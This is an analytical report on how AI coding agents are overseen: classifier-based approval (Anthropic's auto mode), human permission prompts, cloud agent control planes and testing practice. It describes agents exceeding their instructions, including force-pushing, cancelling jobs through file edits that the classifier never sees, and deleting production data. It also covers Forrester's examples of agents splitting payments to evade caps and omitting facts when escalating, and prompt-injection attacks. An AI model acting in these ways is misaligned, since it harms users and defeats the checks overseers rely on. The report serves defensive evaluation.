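| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

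If both checks were required, a dangerous command would run only if the testers and auto mode both missed it. Testers missed 86.4% of the 1,053 commands and auto mode missed 11.0%. If their errors were independent, about 9.5% (0.864 × 0.110), or 100 commands, would get past both. The observed number was 110, or 10.4%.

The testers' errors overlapped somewhat with the classifier's. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so they helped least where the classifier failed. Adding a person to the classifier would have stopped six more commands out of 1,053, but that person would have had to answer every prompt.

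Even this small overlap could be misleading. Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands it used, and if many testers got the same few, one awkward command could account for much of the overlap. The testers also worked without the classifier. People might read a command less carefully if they know a machine has already checked it, or more carefully if the machine sends them only the doubtful ones.

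Fatigue further reduces the value of the second check. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. At a 5% catch rate, again assuming independent errors, 10.5% of dangerous commands would pass both checks.

### How fair the comparison was

Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) and @IT repeat these figures correctly, but Anthropic makes the product, designed the comparison and benefits from the result. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, which makes the product more attractive for long jobs.

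The testers had little at stake because they were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs. A developer whose own database was at risk might have read the prompts more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment can't show which effect was stronger, so 13.6% is a rough estimate for ordinary users. It is even less reliable as an estimate for a senior engineer who reviews one production change a day.

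"Clearly dangerous" commands are also an easier test for a classifier than the mistakes agents usually make. In March Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history.

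The experiment's results don't include a false alarm rate, and a catch rate means little without one, since a checker that refused everything would catch 100%. The best available figure is the 0.4% from March, measured on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. At that rate, a job with 300 checked calls would have about one false alarm, after which the agent usually only has to retry. However, Anthropic's staff may use Claude Code in more predictable ways than its customers do.

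An independent test gave much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 maintenance requests, most of them vague about what the agent was allowed to change. The agent attempted 142 unauthorized changes, and auto mode stopped 27 of them. Fifty-one of the 115 misses were file edits, which never reached the classifier. For example, an agent that could not cancel another user's job by command could still cancel it by deleting it from `jobs.json` in the project folder. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it checked and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

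Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put forbidden targets next to permitted ones. Their setup also encouraged file edits because the usual commands were sometimes unavailable. The test dates from April, and Anthropic has added many rules since. But the gap for file edits comes from auto mode's design, and version control is a poor safeguard if editing a file cancels a colleague's job.

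### What 6.3% and 2.4% are percentages of

Anthropic also compared the two methods in real use. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, Claude Code took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was about as severe as deleting rows from a production database. @IT gives both percentages without saying which sessions they cover, so a reader could conclude that one in sixteen manual sessions ends in serious harm.

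The denominator includes only sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged for review, and only from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A model then graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions in either group.

This matters because the pipeline may flag the two kinds of session at different rates. Suppose it flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. The percentages would then correspond to 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, making auto mode's record slightly worse. The real figures could equally make auto mode look better than Anthropic claims. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept the manual prompts may have done so because their work was riskier.

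Anthropic's tests against attackers are more independent, but their results are harder to attribute to the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to mislead agents through instructions hidden in content they read, and none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But even with no permission checks, the newest Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks, which left the classifier almost nothing to catch.

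In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that an automatic checker is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He describes an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to run an apparently ordinary download tool before the tests, and the tool steals data. He can't see how any version of auto mode would prevent this, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

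### Fewer prompts in better places

Advocates of extended practice can reply that Anthropic compared its classifier with a badly designed approval process. People who get too many alerts start to ignore them, so the usual remedy is to send alerts only for decisions that need a person. In the example of the developer with 100 prompts a day, suppose fixed rules handled 95 of the harmless ones. One in 50 of the remaining prompts would be dangerous, instead of one in 1,000, so the developer would have a much better reason to read them.

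*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that because human attention is limited, a coding agent system that refers more actions to a person can be less safe, as routine requests leave less attention for dangerous ones. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, similarly suggests letting low-risk actions proceed automatically, requiring approval for risky ones, and never allowing some. It also suggests confirming the goal before the agent starts. However, it only hypothesizes that people review less closely as requests accumulate, and leaves this for later studies to test.

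In Anthropic's own data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently do more than click "approve" when a question covers a whole job. But the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they notice danger, since they may reject a plan because they dislike the design or want to add something.

Testers caught 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later, which also fits the fatigue argument. Fewer prompts would prevent much of that decline, but testers were already missing about 83% of the dangerous commands before most of the prompts had appeared. Improving on that early rate would also require clearer prompts, or reviewers who know the system and have a reason to care about it.

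Showing what a command does can make an approval clearer. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. The steps are in a separate file, and if that file is faulty or malicious, the command can delete the source code. Their tool, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container without network access, records which files it changes, and gives a short report to a model that approves or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the earlier state.

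Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, each paired with a harmless twin that used the same request and command. The approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without Caper's report and 1.0% with it. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. They ran both with models from companies other than Anthropic, so the 62.7% does not measure auto mode as sold. They also built the set of tasks themselves. Caper would have been little help at PocketOS, because a deletion at a hosting company can't be tried out from a container without network access.

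The report of effects might help people as well as models, although Wu and colleagues did not test this. A prompt that showed "this command will delete 48,218 files outside the test folder" would be much harder to approve by reflex than one that showed only the name of a clean-up script.

### A layer inside the harness

Auto mode is hard to assign to either camp. Its classifier is a separate model built to check agents, so it is a dedicated layer in the ordinary sense. But it comes with the coding tool, so a team gets it through a software update and has no new platform to buy or operate. It also works alongside rules that users can write. "Deny" rules block an action in every mode, and "ask" rules require a person's approval even in auto mode.

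Anthropic recommends these older controls where a mistake could do serious harm. It advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It also warns that the classifier can lose an instruction such as "don't push" when the harness shortens a long conversation, so it advises a deny rule for users who need a firm guarantee. A company can also forbid the push on the server that holds the code, where the rule applies to its human developers too.

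## Commercial agent control planes compared with existing tools

Auto mode checks the actions of one coding tool. A large company may also have agents that answer customers, pay invoices and search contracts, built by different teams on different suppliers' software. In 2026 the big cloud companies began selling control planes that are supposed to cover all of them. In March, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a product that checks agents' tool calls against a company's rules. Microsoft (2026) released Agent 365 in May for $15 per user per month. Google's identities, registry and gateway for agents became generally available in July, according to *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* (Mitchell, 2026).

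These products are dedicated layers in the plainest sense, but most of their parts resemble tools that large companies already own.

### Seven functions and their older counterparts

IBM divides an agent control plane into eight functions: access control, a registry of agents and tools, execution of tool calls, version management, policy enforcement, request routing, storage of agents' memory, and telemetry (logs, measurements and traces). Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, gives a similar list in *The Agentic Control Plane* and adds gateways that control which models and tools an agent may use and how much it may spend. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes products that do many of the same jobs. The table compares seven of these functions with the tools that do similar work for ordinary software.

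| Function | Established counterpart | What stays the same | What needs adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering agents | Service catalogue | Each program has an entry with an owner and a location | Employees can start agents on their laptops without telling anyone |
| Giving agents identities | Identity and access management | Each caller has credentials and permissions | The record must name both the agent and the person it works for |
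| Enforcing policy | API gateway and policy engine | Fixed rules check the caller, the action and its inputs | Some rules depend on earlier steps or on the user's request |
| Setting budgets | Quotas | A shared counter blocks further use | The unit is tokens, and one request can cost far more than another |
| Recording traces | Application monitoring | Times, errors and calls between programs | The record needs full prompts and responses, which may contain private data |
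| Managing versions | Release management | Test, approve, deploy, roll back | A new model or prompt can change behaviour when the code has not changed |
| Stopping agents | Process control | End the process and revoke its credentials | Jobs the agent has already started elsewhere may continue |

Google's registry affects what an agent can reach, whereas many ordinary service catalogues are only lists, and nothing breaks if a team forgets an entry. Google's gateway checks the registry before it connects an agent to anything, and by default it blocks every connection that no access rule permits, so an agent can't reach a tool that its team forgot to register.

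Agents often share an API key, so revoking it to stop one that misbehaves stops them all. An O'Reilly essay by an employee of Redpanda, which builds products in this field, compares this to a department sharing one badge. Giving each agent its own identity solves the problem, but so would giving each its own key. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* describes agents as a new class of identity risk because they pursue goals, whereas the programs that normally hold such keys follow fixed steps. This difference is a good reason to give agents fewer permissions, but a server can check an agent's credentials in the same way as any other program's. Google's agent identities use SPIFFE, an open standard that companies already used to identify ordinary programs.

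AWS's policy checks also work much like older ones. A gateway intercepts each tool call and compares it with rules written in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. It refuses the call unless some rule permits it and no rule forbids it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a shop where only a user named John may issue refunds, and only of $500 or less. The sample rule checks the name and requires `amount < 500`, so it would refuse John a refund of exactly $500. Fixed rules apply exactly as written, including any mistakes, but testing this one with amounts below, at and above $500 would have caught the error.

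Microsoft writes in *Stay in control as agents become part of everyday work* that Agent 365 lets customers "extend their existing infrastructure for users to agents". This description is consistent with the case for extending existing practice, and Microsoft doesn't claim that the product replaces the older tools.

### Sequences, delegation and intent

An ordinary API gateway judges each request separately. AWS now also offers rules that take earlier steps into account. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, such a rule can require an approval before a transfer, block an action after a set number of repetitions, or keep a running total under a budget. According to Schneider's theory, a monitor can enforce rules of this kind. Banks have long applied similar rules to card payments.

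AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that each rule uses the history of only one policy session. A customer who opened a new conversation for every refund might therefore reset the total each time. A cap in the payment service would not have this gap.

These rules also have drawbacks that Cedar's simpler rules avoid. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS created a separate language for them, Dogwood, because the tools that analyse Cedar rules mathematically can't analyse conditions about past events. A company therefore can't use those tools to prove, for example, that only John can issue refunds. The gateway must also keep a log of past events, and each check may take longer as the log grows. Parallel tool calls can get around a rule that allows a transfer once the agent has called the approval tool. If the agent sends both calls at once, the transfer may go through while the manager is still deciding.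 To prevent this, the rule must require the manager's approval, but this requirement is easy to miss when testing one call at a time.

Passing authority from one agent to another needs more adaptation. The O'Reilly essay proposes that an agent should have only the permissions shared by the user and every agent in the chain. If a user with permissions *U* has an agent with permissions *A*, and that agent passes part of the job to a second agent with permissions *B*, the second agent may use only the permissions in *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *B*.

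For example, suppose a clerk is allowed to read orders and issue refunds. The clerk's agent is allowed to do both and also send email, and it delegates some research to a second agent that is allowed to read orders and send email. The only permission all three share is reading orders, so the research agent may do nothing else on this job. A server that checked only the research agent's own credentials would also let it send email. An existing standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, partly supports carrying this chain of identities, but according to the essay, most deployed systems don't represent the chain.

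Older access control has no real way to check whether an action matches what the user wanted, because it has no record of the user's request. Google Cloud's *Overview* of semantic governance describes a product that tries to do this. When a model proposes a tool call, Google's gateway intercepts it and sends it to a second model, along with the user's prompt, the conversation and the company's rules in plain English. The second model allows or denies the call. If a user asks for a summary of a calendar and the agent tries to send an email, the second model should deny the call even though the agent has permission to send email.

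This check does the same job as auto mode's classifier, but for any agent behind the gateway that uses a supported model provider. The overview gives neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate, so a customer can't tell from it how well the check works. The checker also reads the chat history, which may contain text from a hostile email. Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier to keep such text out.

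In another of Google's examples, the checker applies a rule against automatic refunds above $75 to an $89 order. The model is a poor choice for this check, because a Cedar rule could compare the two numbers without risk of misjudging them. Google calls access management, rate limits and network security essential and says that semantic governance doesn't replace them.

### Forrester's criticism

*Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, argues that most companies control an agent's credentials, log its tool calls and send risky actions to a person, but do not control the reasoning that connects these actions. An agent can therefore follow every rule and still produce an outcome the rules were meant to prevent. Forrester proposes five tests for such outcomes and says vendors have not yet solved them. The table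 lists Forrester's examples next to ordinary controls that might catch each one.

| Test | Forrester's example | Possible ordinary control |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a rule's intent | The agent splits a $5,000 payment into five transfers to avoid a $1,000 cap | A running total for each invoice |
| Noticing accumulation | The agent makes 200 permitted lookups and compiles a customer database | A limit on records per user per day |
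| Noticing other agents | Five agents each contact the same customer on one day | One contact log that all five must use |
| Honest escalation | The agent recommends a supplier to a manager and omits a lawsuit and a failed audit | An approval form that takes both from company records |
| Keeping to the goal | Asked for the cheapest compliant cloud host, the agent picks a faster one that costs 40% more | A price comparison next to the recommendation |

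The first three examples require a record that covers several actions or agents, but not knowledge of what any agent was thinking. For the split payment, Forrester describes a vendor whose software ties payments to the invoice number and allows only one per invoice, and acknowledges that this works without any understanding of the agent's plan.

The last two cases are better evidence for Forrester's claim, because the agent's mistake was in what it chose to emphasise. The approval form works only if somebody anticipated that lawsuits would matter. But human staff also leave inconvenient facts out of recommendations, which is partly why purchasing departments use standard forms.

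It is also unclear how a company could govern an agent's reasoning directly. Forrester points out that a company may be unable to see the plan or prompts of an agent it buys from another firm. The agent's own explanation would be weak evidence, like the "confession" at PocketOS.

Forrester describes three ways vendors try to control planning. In one, the agent works inside a process that a person has designed, with fixed points for approvals and escalation. This is predictable, but somebody has to set the constraints in advance, and they don't change during the run. In another, the vendor's platform writes the plan and gives the agent one approved step at a time. Forrester objects that this removes the ability the customer bought the agent for and reduces the agent to "a glorified function call".

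The remaining approach lets the agent plan but checks the plan before the plan runs. The checker translates the plan into a standard form, then blocks it, narrows it or asks a person. Forrester thinks this approach has the clearest path to becoming a standard, since control planes could give less trust to agents that do not expose their plans. However, the agent may not follow the plan it submitted.

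Infrastructure engineers already check plans in this way. Terraform, a common tool for setting up cloud servers, can save a list of intended changes for a policy engine or a colleague to review, and then carry out exactly that list. An agent isn't bound to its plan in the same way, so if it meets an error at step three, it may do something nobody reviewed. A harness could force the agent to submit a new plan after every unexpected result, but in an unpredictable job this would amount to checking each action.

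Forrester also describes vendors that block individual tools or credentials, others that limit each agent's standing permissions, and a few that watch for unusual behaviour and stop the run. It concludes that no vendor covers everything and advises companies to combine several.

In TechRadar's *Govern AI agents before they go rogue*, Joe Logan, chief information officer at the software company iManage, recommends treating agent governance as an extension of existing IT governance. He wants companies to define the sequence of steps for each use case instead of letting the model choose it. This is sensible when the steps are known, but then a workflow would be enough and the company may not need an agent.

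### A control plane without a model

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) proposes a control plane made only of ordinary code, which avoids the weaknesses of model-based checkers. It governs coding agents' instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, and the process the agents have to follow. Madatha, who works at the IT services company Happiest Minds, doesn't claim that permissions, sandboxes or orchestration are new.

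The prototype, Rel(AI)Build, stores each approved agent definition with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. When a developer installs the definition, the program recomputes the hash and stops if it differs from the stored one. Each agent also belongs to one of five permission tiers. A read-only agent can search files but can't run shell commands, and the program won't install a read-only definition that lists a shell tool.

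In Claude Code and Cursor, a further check compares each shell command with patterns from known attacks, such as downloading a script and running it immediately. The control plane also divides the work into phases, including specification, design, implementation, testing and review. It does not close a phase until the required records exist, and if automatic repair fails three times, it escalates to a person.

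Madatha tested the prototype with 10 altered files, 15 definitions that requested too many permissions and 20 dangerous commands or file paths, and it caught all 45. As Madatha says, this confirms only that the detectors recognise inputs built to trigger them. The paper doesn't measure how much the phases slow developers down or whether the resulting software is better. In a single trial project with 26 requirements, the control plane found one requirement that had code but no registered test, and blocked the merge until somebody fixed the gap.

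Some of the mechanisms are weaker than they first appear:

- The agent itself must report which files it changed for which requirement. If it doesn't, the control plane raises a warning later, after the edit.
- The audit log stores a hash of each line's own content. Anyone who changes a line can recompute its hash, and the check as described would not notice a missing line.
- The prototype writes permissions in the formats of seven coding tools, but several of these, including Codex and Windsurf, have little or no enforcement of them at that level.

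A separate check for prompt changes has a similar problem. It divides the number of distinct words the old and new versions share by the number of distinct words across both, and treats a score of at least 0.80 as low risk. Adding *k* new words to a prompt with *n* distinct words gives a score of *n*/(*n* + *k*). If the prompt has 100 distinct words, adding one gives 0.99, and an attacker could add 25 and still be rated low risk. The check can therefore miss attacks that add a few critical words, though Madatha argues that it is suited to catching them. The hash is much better at detecting such edits, since changing a single letter changes it.

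Madatha also surveyed 10,008 public GitHub repositories to find out how developers manage these files, and mainly found that 10.1% of the configuration files were exact copies of files in independent repositories. But 24,436 of the 30,581 files were GitHub Actions workflows, which automate ordinary software tasks. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often developers copy agent files, though Madatha presents it as evidence about agent configurations.

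The figures for agent files alone are more relevant. Developers had never revised 58% of the 6,145 files, though many were only a few months old. Only 31 of the 6,145 declared permissions, compared with a third of the workflow files. Madatha calls the comparison only indicative because the program that searched for declarations was unreliable. If the comparison is roughly right, teams already declare permissions more often in workflow files in the same repositories, and could do the same in their agent files without a new control plane.

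### What a central layer costs

Every check adds some delay. Google's overview promises transparency about delay and cost but gives no typical figure for either. If a fixed rule takes 5 milliseconds per check and a model takes half a second, checking 200 tool calls adds one second with the rule and 100 seconds with the model. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* also requires agents to call their model without streaming, so an agent can't show a response word by word as the model writes it. Because the checker reads the chat history, it may process more text with each call, much as a looping agent does.

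An outage in a shared gateway also affects every agent behind it at once. If the gateway is unavailable 0.1% of the time, that is almost nine hours a year. Google lets a company put one gateway and one policy engine in a central project and use them for agents in many other projects. This is convenient for administrators, but a fault in either one could affect every department at once. A company can reduce the risk by running several copies, at extra expense.

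Dependence on the vendor is harder to reduce. AI News describes a tension between Google's governance functions and the commitment to its platform that they require. Snowflake recommends a control plane that works with any model or framework, although it also sells its own platform. Open-source rule languages such as Cedar help somewhat, because other companies can run them too. But the sample rule about John's refunds names a particular AWS gateway and uses that gateway's name for the tool. A customer who switched vendors would have to rewrite and retest such rules.

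The most serious limitation is that a gateway checks only what passes through it. AWS says its product intercepts all agent traffic "through" its gateways, but that description doesn't cover an agent that calls a service directly, as the agent at PocketOS did. Microsoft acknowledges that many agents on employees' computers run outside its customers' controls. In May it announced tools to find them, starting with OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, on Windows devices. Registry links to AWS and Google were then in preview, and the ability to start, stop and delete agents there was still planned.

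Finding the stray agents helps, but a company can also stop agents from bypassing the gateway. It can give the credentials for its database and payment service only to the gateway, and have both services refuse every other caller. The gateway therefore needs endpoint controls to be complete, and the company would have to set one up for each service it wanted to protect.

### A thousand agents

The case for a central layer is strongest in companies with too many agents to configure by hand. If a rule changes and 1,000 agents each have their own copy, a 99.9% chance of updating each copy correctly leaves only about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that all the copies are right. Microsoft reports more than 100,000 agents on its own systems, over 100 times the number in this example.

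A mistake in a central rule can also affect all 1,000 agents at once. AWS and Google therefore let customers run a new rule without enforcing it and record what it would have blocked. Firewall rules are commonly introduced the same way. This could catch a mistyped limit before it halts all of a company's customer service.

A company with many agents has good reason to control them centrally, while a firm with five could probably configure each one by hand. Large companies already manage employees' permissions centrally and often route requests between programs through shared gateways. A company with these tools could put its agents behind them and add separate accounts, token quotas and better logs. A new product would help most if the company's agents run on several clouds or often delegate work to one another, because the company would otherwise have to connect the older tools itself.

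The vendors' evidence doesn't establish how much their products help. IBM's survey found that 96% of enterprises use agents "in some capacity", which could mean one experiment, and the figure doesn't measure how many use a control plane. Snowflake cites a customer that builds marketing audiences 90% faster, but that doesn't measure how well the product controls agents. Google Cloud quotes Commerzbank, a large German bank, as "actively evaluating" its registry and gateway, so the bank had not yet reported results.

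Neither these companies nor Forrester offers independent figures on how widely businesses use control planes or whether the businesses that use them have fewer failures. A useful study would compare similar teams with and without a control plane and count unauthorized actions, outages and blocked legitimate work. The teams without one would need properly configured permissions, quotas and logs, or the study would have the same weak baseline as the simulated shop.

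## How agent projects are tested, and what the tests miss

Companies without a control plane rely on ordinary engineering practice, including tests. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined how 157 open-source agent projects limit and test what their agents do. They concluded that current practice gives only partial protection against high-risk actions. That conclusion could support either dedicated assurance layers or extended engineering practice, because the protection may be partial if tests cannot catch agents' mistakes or if nobody has written the tests that would.

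### What 157 projects contain

Dai and colleagues searched GitHub for phrases such as "AI agent" and "coding agent". They kept projects that had at least 100 stars in May 2026, included a runnable program, and let a model take actions such as running commands or editing files. Nearly half of the projects are for writing or maintaining software. The rest include personal assistants, research tools and agents that operate a browser.

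Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests, and recorded their findings in four layers. Execution surfaces are the routes through which an agent can act, such as a command line, a browser or a plugin. Safeguards are the controls on those routes. Testing artifacts include tests, benchmarks and evaluation scripts. Risk scenarios are chains of steps that could end in harm, such as when a web page influences a later command. Reviewers had to cite something in the project's files for each record, so the study can show whether a safeguard exists but not whether it works.

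Nearly all the projects give their agents serious powers, and in 148 of them the agent can run commands. Of these 148, 137 have some form of approval or authorization, 103 have a sandbox or similar isolation, and 98 have rules about what the agent may do. The figure for approval or authorization is hard to interpret because it covers both a person confirming a command and a server checking the caller's token. Confirmation by a person may be weak protection, since Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026.

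In 155 projects, stored credentials could become reachable by tools or other programs, as PocketOS's token was. Of these projects, 56 have no visible mechanism for isolating or hiding the credentials.

The projects contain these kinds of test:

| Kind of test | Projects | Share of 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Tests of security or safety limits | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
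| Tests of prompt injection and similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

Even a well-tested project like the browser agent browser-use can have a gap in its tests. The existing tests confirm that the agent can't visit forbidden sites, even when extra text in the address could cause the check to fail, and that the software removes password fields from a page before passing it to the model. But Dai and colleagues found no test in which a web page contains instructions for the agent, even though the model can run code in the browser.

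They report that 97.8% of affected projects lack tests of this kind. That appears to mean 44 of the 45 projects in which they traced a path from untrusted text to a sensitive action. Far more than 45 projects are probably exposed, since 119 of the 157 can operate a browser and any web page may contain hostile text.

The study also lists "inconsistent control across overlapping action paths" for 152 projects, but it counts any project that offers more than one way to take the same action, such as deleting a file through a file tool, a shell command or a plugin. The reviewers did not establish that all 152 projects guard one route and neglect another. They did find that controls often cover these routes unevenly, which matters because an agent needs only one unguarded route to delete the file.

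### Tests nobody has written

Most of the gaps the study found are missing tests, so it can't show that testing is inadequate for agents. Nothing technical prevents browser-use from adding a test page with a hostile instruction, and eight projects already test for such attacks. Dai and colleagues recommend that every dangerous route have a test that fails when someone removes its safeguard. Testers have long used a similar method, mutation testing, in which they break a program on purpose and count how many of the faults their tests detect. For a browser agent, a developer could delete the line that blocks forbidden sites and run the tests. If they all still pass, none of them checks that the block works.

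*Tangent* (Pan, Stennett and colleagues, 2026), another study of open-source agent projects, counts individual tests. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that *Tangent* found only 7–8% of tests concern security, performance, resilience, privacy or compliance with policy (Pan worked on both papers). This is compatible with the 60.5% of projects that have security tests, because a project is included in that figure even if only one of its 500 tests concerns security. Most of the 7–8% are security tests, so tests of what an agent does when a tool times out are even rarer.

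Some of this neglect is understandable. Huo and colleagues point out that two different replies to the same question may both be correct, which makes it hard to define a test's expected output. Tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse record traces in which many faults are visible, but these tools are separate from the programs that run a project's tests, so developers who spot a fault in a trace rarely turn it into a permanent test. There is also no accepted measure of when an agent has been tested enough. According to *Tangent*, developers rely on project-specific judgements, such as which unusual cases to test or what failure rate to accept.

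*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building and maintaining agents and found that testing had the largest share of contributions. But evidence from real engineering work or long operation was limited, so developers have many methods to choose from but little information about which ones still help after a year of use.

Advocates of a dedicated layer can cite these missing tests as another reason to provide protection centrally. But a shared project could also provide the tests, for example a standard set of hostile web pages that developers could use to test any browser agent.

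### One small agent, tested step by step

Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, adapted ordinary testing methods to agents at BMW and Amazon Web Services. One prototype helps drivers and can book workshop appointments. In one test, a customer who needs winter tyres asks whether next Monday would work. A correct agent looks up the free appointments and books one.

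Kohl and colleagues check the trace because an ordinary test that compares the program's output with a fixed text would fail whenever the model's wording changed. Scripted responses replace the model during the greeting and vehicle check, so the conversation always reaches the same point. The real model then handles the request for tyres. The test passes if the trace contains a call to the tool that lists appointments and a call that books appointment IX94 for winter tyres.

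This kind of scripted stand-in is called a mock. It makes tests faster and cheaper, and it can also produce harmful actions on demand. A developer could script the mock to try to cancel every appointment in the workshop, then check that the calendar software rejects the request. The mock attempts this in every test, while a real model might attempt it once in 100,000 conversations.

A developer can also keep the real model and replace the tools with fakes. Suppose a fake calendar has one free appointment on Monday and one on Tuesday. After the run, the test checks that the calendar contains exactly one new booking, on Monday, that the trace shows no other call that changes data, and that the agent's reply gives the time of the booking.

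Kohl and colleagues' test is less strict. As printed, it checks only that the agent made the right calls, so an agent that also booked a second appointment would pass. So would an agent that booked Monday but told the customer to come on Tuesday, because the test ignores the reply.

Even with fake tools, the test machine should hold no production credentials, since PocketOS's agent found its token while working in staging.

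The next step is to inject faults. Suppose the fake calendar saves the booking but times out before confirming it. An agent that tries again will book the customer twice. The test should require either a single booking or a reply that the booking may or may not have succeeded. The usual remedy is to give each booking request its own number and keep that number on retries, so that the calendar can ignore duplicates.

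*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives simple example tests for a search tool. One makes the search service raise a connection error and checks that the tool returns an error message, and another simulates a rate limit and checks for a retry. These tests cover only the tool, so a developer would still need to check what the agent does with the error message. Huo and colleagues note that agent frameworks rarely offer ways to inject faults, but a developer can write a fake tool that returns any error. The fake tool could also return a calendar entry with the note "Cancel all other appointments", to test the agent against the kind of attack that only eight of the 157 projects test for.

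Metamorphic testing checks how results relate to one another, so testers don't need to know the right answer in advance. Kohl and colleagues suggest asking an agent in English, German and Chinese for events in Munich. The replies will differ, but the agent should call the same tool with the same city each time.

Kohl and colleagues recommend many quick tests of single components, fewer tests of how the components work together, and fewer still of the whole agent. Each change to the agent triggers the tests, and a failure stops the release. They report that this helped their developers find faults sooner, but they did not compare teams with and without such tests.

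They also report that their tests cover 96% of the driver agent's code, but this is little evidence of how the model behaves. The coverage report includes 136 statements of ordinary code, and a single statement that calls the model can lead to any sequence of tool calls.

### What 300 clean runs show

An agent can pass a test and fail it on the next run. Suppose it books a customer twice in one run out of 100. A test that runs once will miss the fault 99% of the time, so the developer has to repeat the test.

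Let *p* be the chance that a run fails. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the limit is about 3/300, or 1%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, 300 clean runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

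A limit of 1% still allows many failures in a busy system. The table shows figures assuming 10,000 runs a day and $0.58 per run, the input cost calculated earlier for a run with twenty model calls.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures per day the limit still allows | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 | $17 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | $174 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | $1,740 |
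| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | $17,400 |

If one of the 300 runs fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Developers sometimes rerun an unreliable test until it passes and ignore the earlier failures. With an agent, this discards the information that the repeated runs were meant to provide.

The runs must also resemble real use. Three hundred repetitions of the winter tyre request support a claim about that request only. Thirty clean runs of each of ten requests put an upper limit of 1% on the average failure rate across the ten, but a limit of about 10% on the rate for any single request. A run is clean if no check failed, so 300 clean runs of Kohl and colleagues' test, which has no check for duplicate bookings, would not show whether the agent makes them.

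Ge and colleagues point out that a change to a model, prompt or tool interface can affect behaviour that developers had already accepted, and Kohl and colleagues recommend testing after any such change. The 300 runs are evidence about only one combination of model, prompt and tool interface, so the developer has to start again from zero after an update. Repeating the tests is expensive when they use the real model. Tests with a mocked model are cheap to repeat, but a new model can't alter their results because they never call it.

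Repeated runs are also an impractical way to estimate the risk of rare disasters, so it makes more sense to test the controls that should prevent them. To support the claim that an agent deletes a production database less than once in a million runs, a company would need three million runs without a deletion, at a cost of about $1.7 million. But a developer can script a mock model to request the deletion and check in a few seconds that the database rejects the request. One such test for each route is enough until somebody changes the permissions or adds a route.

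### Failures that tests did not catch

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) draws on 16,586 user reports from the public GitHub pages of 13 models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which reports described safety failures, which left 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of these. The failures arose in ordinary work, without an attacker.

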